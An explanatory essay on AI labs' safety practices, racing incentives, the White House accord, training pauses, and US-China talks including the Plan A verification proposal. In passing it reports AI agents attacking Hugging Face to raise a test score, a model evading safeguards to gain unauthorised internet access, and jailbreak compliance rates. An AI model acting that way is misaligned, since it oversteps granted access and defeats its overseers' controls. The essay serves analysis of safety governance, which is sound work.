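The clearest complaint from an insider is about the priority given to products, rather than about competition with China. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had then secured to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team the next year. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, said when he left that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products".

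### American and Chinese developers compared

Chinese models have done badly in American tests. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, found that with a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. The Center belongs to a government that is competing with China, so it would be useful for a neutral laboratory to repeat the test, but a gap that large probably isn't an artefact of the method.

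Companies' safety practices divide less neatly by country. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, graded eight developers in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu all scored in the D range. xAI and Meta should have done better if weak safety practice came from working under a government that feels behind in the race. The grades partly measure what companies publish, so they would miss good work kept private.

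However, Stanford HAI's 2026 survey counted more papers on responsible AI from China in 2025 (812) than from the United States (394). China publishes more AI papers of every kind, and "responsible AI" includes privacy and fairness as well as the control of powerful systems. The count is good evidence that Chinese researchers work on the subject, but it shows very little about how carefully DeepSeek tests a model before release.

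### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all American companies, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor also checks it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

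Banks have similar layers, and they make sense for AI. The signatories had recent reasons to want them because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which could eventually become law.

But nothing forces a company to comply with the accord. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no mention of consequences for breaking it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Evaluators who depend on a company for future contracts have a reason to judge it leniently.

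The accord also puts no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An audit might catch a badly secured data centre, but it wouldn't stop a company from training its next model before anyone understood the last one. A company that waited would still lose ground to the other five.

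### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI has interrupted training at least twice, both times after a security incident. The first pause came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and others while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026).

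Anthropic's delay is more interesting evidence about racing because no incident prompted it. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, or how reliably it does what its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on new capabilities to alignment and related problems, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

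*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as considering a six-week pretraining pause very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project thinks the pause gains very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the project's model the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

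These judgements are compatible because a company can lose customers through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the company can start in January with better methods and make up most of the lost time. But its competitors can still release a stronger model first.

The benefit also extends beyond the two or three days. If better security stops a theft, or an improvement in alignment carries over to later models, the delay will be worthwhile even if capabilities arrive on schedule. The estimate covers only the postponed training run, and moving 100 skilled people away from capability work presumably slows Anthropic further. Outsiders can't yet judge what those people will achieve.

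Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capability research. The wait is much shorter than the six-week training delay, but it applies to every new model and so slows the loop in which one AI helps to build the next. Lifland expects that keeping it up throughout a takeoff would postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. The wait would therefore have several times the effect of the training delay, provided that Anthropic keeps to it when progress is fastest and the temptation to drop it is greatest.

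### Amodei's proposed law

In the same essay Amodei outlined a federal law with five parts:

- **Risk assessments.** A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Outside tests.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Independent experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
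- **A speed limit.** Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors.
- **Pacing.** Capabilities could advance past certain thresholds only if safety and security improved as well.

The government could also block a release, or even internal training, that posed an unacceptable risk. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied could still be sued for harm caused by its carelessness.

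The advantage of a mandatory wait over a voluntary pause is that every American competitor would have to wait too. Embedded evaluators matter most in the short term, because without them a company could claim to be waiting while secretly using its best model to develop the next one. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators.

Lifland supports the first three parts but would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research than argue about whether each model is safe. Risk assessment is still so unreliable that a regulator would constantly face disputed judgement calls, while compute is easier to count. He expects the 60–90 day wait to postpone a superhuman AI researcher by about two months, even if the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. He also doubts Amodei's premise that good choices by American companies can make the risks very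 small. He thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on lawsuits and on leaving states free to act, but doubts that operating carefully is enough to make superintelligence safe.

### When competition rewards safety

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety through what he calls a race to the top. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few people do this, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

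This seems plausible while skilled researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. Mowshowitz objects that people who want a job at Anthropic may cite whatever they think the company wants to hear. He also argues that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, so it draws its competitors into that race as well as the one for better safety. Amodei acknowledges the tension but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

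Anthropic's commercial success shows that a company can invest in safety and still compete. Karpf describes Anthropic as winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. Safety may not have caused this success, since customers may just like Claude's programming ability. Some customers also penalise restraint, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

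OpenAI's pauses suggest another incentive. A company whose agents break into other people's systems risks lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so even a purely selfish company would pay to prevent such break-ins. This incentive protects the public best against visible, survivable accidents, and much less against a catastrophe so severe that no one could sue afterwards.

### Other reasons why safety spending is low

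Competition worsens underspending on safety, but a company with no competitors might still spend too little, because the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Karpf blames the present danger on companies that want market share and investors' money and face few legal limits.

Scarce talent is another explanation. There may be too few good alignment researchers to use more money well, and people who train models aren't necessarily good at detecting whether those models are deceptive. But Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people shows that some of the shortage was a choice, since those employees were available before November and the company had them working on capabilities.

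People also disagree about the risk. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand has little reason to slow down, with or without a rival. Such disagreement may explain some differences between companies, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's behaviour well, because its leaders take the danger seriously and still gave safety a small share of research compute in July. Competition and the lower compute needs of safety work explain Anthropic's choice more convincingly.

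### Rivalry between companies and between states

An American developer's closest competitors are usually other American developers. By Amodei's figures, American companies are a few months apart, and Chinese models are rarely more than 6–12 months behind the American ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over a domestic competitor, but only 12–23% of a 6–12 month lead over a Chinese one. These figures suggest that fear of losing customers to one another discourages delay more than fear of China does. If the best Chinese models are only three months behind, as Raschka's estimate for open-weight models suggests, the two pressures are about equal.

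A company that worried only about China could do more safety work without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that takes the extra compute for safety from serving customers instead of from capability research. Customers get worse service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. In Gan's main example, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% if the developer does most of the extra safety work early. A company that chooses not to do this is more likely to be protecting revenue than national security, although it needs some of that revenue to pay for the next model.

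Rivalry between states has a stronger effect on government policy and on how long anyone is willing to stop. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that racing between companies and countries may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The US government could remove much of the pressure between American companies by making them all wait, but in September it chose an accord without penalties. The reasons probably include Trump's promise to win a race with China, industry lobbying and a general dislike of regulation.

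Amodei won't support a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He wants chip controls and other restrictions to preserve the American lead while companies slow down, which might give them room to wait weeks or months. A report relayed by Fudan University, in Shanghai, similarly concludes that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind without making AI much safer. It proposes that laboratories in several countries pause together under verification. If Lifland is right that safety needs years, an American law can't provide that much time without China's cooperation.

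## US–China talks and the Plan A proposal for a verified slowdown

The United States and China opened official talks on AI in 2026. By early December they had agreed to exchange views, to warn each other about AI incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans involved in military decisions. None of this limits how fast anyone develops AI. In July, the AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal for an agreement that would set such limits, *AI 2040*, better known as Plan A.

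### What the two governments agreed

Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping agreed in May to start government talks on AI, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Officials discussed AI alongside trade just before Xi's visit to Washington in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

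After the summit, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. They are almost identical, but the White House expected the next exchange "by" November, while China's State Council expected it "in" November. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text calls it AI.

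The channel's purpose and use are not very clear. The White House didn't define what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. For example, it is hard to say whether Washington would have had to warn Beijing about the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

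The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

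In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an American audience that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel was therefore still at least partly a plan six weeks after the summit. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, doesn't report whether the exchange planned for November had taken place.

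Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is only the US account, and it is imprecise. Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" actions, and the second wording would allow AI to make smaller strikes without human involvement. He didn't explain how either country would check the other's compliance, or whether an officer who approves an AI's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

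Bessent also insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to restrict renting advanced chips to Chinese companies. Tariffs were still unsettled, and the two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The bargain in Plan A

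Plan A is a recommendation written as a story. After a series of frightening AI incidents, an American president in 2028 or 2029 concludes that the United States can't safely slow down alone and offers China a joint arrangement, which China accepts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. The AI Futures Project thinks that in this story it would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

Kokotajlo described the plan's four principles in the interview with Rodriguez and Cox. The two governments would prohibit a rapid takeoff. Developers would publish how they train their models and what they do in their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Companies in several countries could then catch up with the leader, which would prevent any one company or state from pulling far ahead. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy the data centres the other had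 built since signing it.

The fourth principle resembles deterrence by sabotage, except that both sides consent to it beforehand. Each might hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Or they might build their data centres in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where a rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a war. This is meant to return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the agreement if it breaks down. Otherwise a race that restarted after five years would go much faster than the one they had stopped.

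AI would keep improving under Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, describes a shared ceiling on capabilities that the US and China would raise together from the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at about the level of the best human experts and set huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on alignment inside guarded data centres. Each country would regulate its own companies, and other countries would get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

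The pause could last until alignment was solved, but the AI Futures Project doesn't want it to be long. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, and any secret project would keep working throughout. Better chips and algorithms would also eventually let a university laboratory train a dangerous AI system, and counting data centres would then no longer help.

### How inspectors would check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips. New ones are fairly easy to follow because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them, so both countries could post inspectors at the factories and allow sales only to licensed customers. Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much power as a city, and sales records would help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten.

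They would then have to know what the chips were doing. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange updates constantly, while chips that answer customers' questions need to communicate much less. Inspectors could restrict the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to serve customers but not enough to train. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which such limits separated the two kinds of work.

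*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* estimates that, with one year's notice, governments could securely limit connections to 100 kilobits per second. At that speed, sending one copy of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each (8 trillion bits), would take about two and a half years.

A network tap reveals more because it copies the traffic between chips for an inspector's equipment to analyse, without interrupting the work. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps inside a data centre would add 0.2–1.5% to its initial cost. The taps would probably have to sample the traffic at random, because there is too much to capture in full. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work on a machine they trust and check whether the results match.

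A company won't want a foreign government reading its code or its customers' questions. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form, and inspectors learn only what both sides agreed to disclose. Engineers could fit the system to existing chips, but it depends on guards and physical inspections to make sure the taps are on the right cables.

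Astral Codex Ten expects the monitoring technology to take one to two years to build. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware would cost several billion dollars, around 1% of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026. Money is therefore not much of an obstacle. Reliability could be an obstacle, because engineers have so far built only prototypes, and a government determined to cheat would test the technology far harder than a laboratory experiment does.

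### What each side could still hide

The AI Futures Project expects some cheating. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that if China started diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of the diversion. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

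Chip smuggling suggests this may be optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence, mostly in indictments and investigative journalism, that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of the true total was about 3% of the world's AI compute at the time, more than double the top of the range for Plan A. The comparison is a little unfair to Plan A, because many smuggled chips are probably in ordinary data centres that China would declare, and inspectors would have powers that journalists lack.

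The United States could cheat too, and more easily. China would need to conceal about one in 13 of its current chips to hide 0.75% of the world's chips, but the United States would need to conceal only about one in 100.

The progress a hidden project could make depends on how badly a shortage of chips slows research. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, half of them used for AI research. The agreement takes full effect in 2030, when developers are roughly a year of full-speed work away from superintelligence. In one branch, a secret Chinese project with 500,000 H100-equivalents finishes that work in about 2044.

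So a project with 1/200 of the research compute takes about 14 times as long. This fits a simple rule in which research speed rises with the square root of the number of chips, since the square root of 200 is about 14. Under this rule, a secret project that needs *t* years must hide 0.5/*t*² of the world's chips. The table compares this with a stricter rule, in which half the chips means half the speed and the hidden share is 0.5/*t*. The table assumes that everyone else reaches superintelligence in 2040.

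| Lead gained by cheating | Years available | Share to hide, square-root rule | Share to hide, proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a tie in 2040) | 10 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 1 year | 9 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.8% | 6.3% |
| 5 years | 5 | 2% | 10% |

The median hidden project (1.5 million chips, or 0.75%) would finish almost two years ahead under the square-root rule. Under the proportional rule, nobody could hide enough chips to matter. Astral Codex Ten reports that, by the AI Futures Project's own calculation, a project with 1.5% of the chips would need more than a decade. That estimate falls between the two and leaves a thin margin for an agreement meant to last ten years.

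The cheater would also have to avoid being caught all that time. If inspectors, spies and defectors together had a 25% chance of exposing the project each year, it would have a 10% chance of lasting eight years. The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project in its scenario would have less than a 10% chance of success overall, and concludes that cheating wouldn't be worth it. One reader objected that slowing the United States would benefit China even if its secret project failed. That is a good reason for China to sign, but a weaker reason to cheat, because exposure could end the slowdown China wanted.

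A breakthrough in algorithms would upset these calculations, since a hidden project might then need very few chips. According to a reply in the discussion under *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, sudden improvements of that size have rarely been made with far less than frontier compute. The plan also aims to hold back new algorithms so that progress comes mostly from adding chips, because a secret project could copy a published idea but would have to build its own data centre.

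That choice creates a different danger, which is that the extra chips could allow a very fast takeoff if the rules broke down. Tom Davidson of Forethought calls these chips "dry tinder". Kill switches are meant to address this danger, but they would have to work and somebody would have to be willing to use them. A variant of the plan would restrict the supply of chips instead and let algorithms improve. The AI Futures Project considers it a serious alternative to its own version.

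### Whether either government would sign

The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that the story treats each government as a single person. An American president can't simply reorganise the industry and bind the country for a decade, because private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money and courts would hear the lawsuits. Kratsios's warning about global governance also suggests that the current administration would object to the plan in principle.

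China might see no need for a deal. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the most thorough of the critiques, argues that a confident country that leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation won't accept some of the most intrusive inspections in history just because it is eight months behind in AI. A contributor to the plan concedes that China would have much less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but replies that the United States would then have more. An agreement is probably easiest to reach when neither side is sure of winning.

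Under Plan A, the United States would give up a lead that Anthropic and many officials want to widen. Kokotajlo argues that the lead is worth little to a country that can't control its own AI, or whose president could use superintelligence to end its democracy. He thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues, and he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even with Plan A. Someone who thinks the danger in a race is only a few per cent has little reason to give up the lead.

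Under Plan A, years of published research would also bring dozens of developers close to superintelligence. If the agreement then failed, governments could destroy the new chips, but the developers would still know the methods. As under the Baruch Plan, the state that is ahead would have to share knowledge it couldn't take back.

A lack of trust between the two countries is less of a problem for inspections than for the decisions that follow them. The critique points out that Plan A has detailed rules for monitoring what each country does but almost none for deciding what it may do. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it, so the two presidents threaten and shout at each other until Xi gives way. The AI Futures Project replies that it would welcome a better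 procedure, and that transparency would be better than the present situation even without one.

That reply understates the risk of the kill switches. They make every dispute more dangerous, including those unrelated to AI safety, and a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain by destroying everyone's chips. As with deterrence by sabotage, it would also be hard to tell when a rival had crossed the threshold for using the switches. Two governments would be reckless to install them before agreeing how to settle disputes.

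### Incumbents and surveillance

Licensed chips and guarded data centres would favour the companies that already have them. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, and small developers and poorer countries rely on open-weight models. The AI Futures Project argues that publishing research would help newcomers more than licensing would hurt them, and says the plan would still work without the open-weight ban. Dropping the ban would make it easier to believe the claim that the plan would spread power.

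A government could use the monitoring equipment to spy on its own citizens. The plan sets aside some compute that keeps no record of what users ask, but according to the critique, this fully private portion is capped at 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the eventual cap on compute without such protection is 100 billion. At those limits, only about a millionth of the total would be fully private, when nearly every business and political campaign would be using AI. The contributor who replied to the critique would accept a much larger private share, and argues that a race won by one or two companies would leave people even more exposed.

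Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers a different fear, that governments would have to control ordinary computers. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules wouldn't reach a laptop or a phone. Linking many small chips is a poor substitute, and the largest training run of that kind has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. This doesn't address the privacy of what people send to a data centre.

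### Preparing to slow down without agreeing to

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further than Plan A, proposing that the United States and China lead a halt to dangerous AI development, with chip tracking to verify it. Most of the support inside the industry is for something milder. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A government could back that effort without deciding whether to slow down.

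Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects an American slowdown to slow China as well, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones. That would make regulating first less risky, but only while China remained a follower.

The Institute for Progress has proposed a narrower, conditional version of pacing. A conditional slowdown is easier to agree to because nobody gives anything up until the condition is met. However, it is hard to choose a condition that both countries can observe. The speed of AI research would be the natural choice, but METR could estimate it only within a wide range, even with inside access to Anthropic. The amount of compute used for research would be easier to check if the monitoring equipment existed. That equipment would take a year or two to build, so a government that started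 work on it only after the condition was met could easily be too late.
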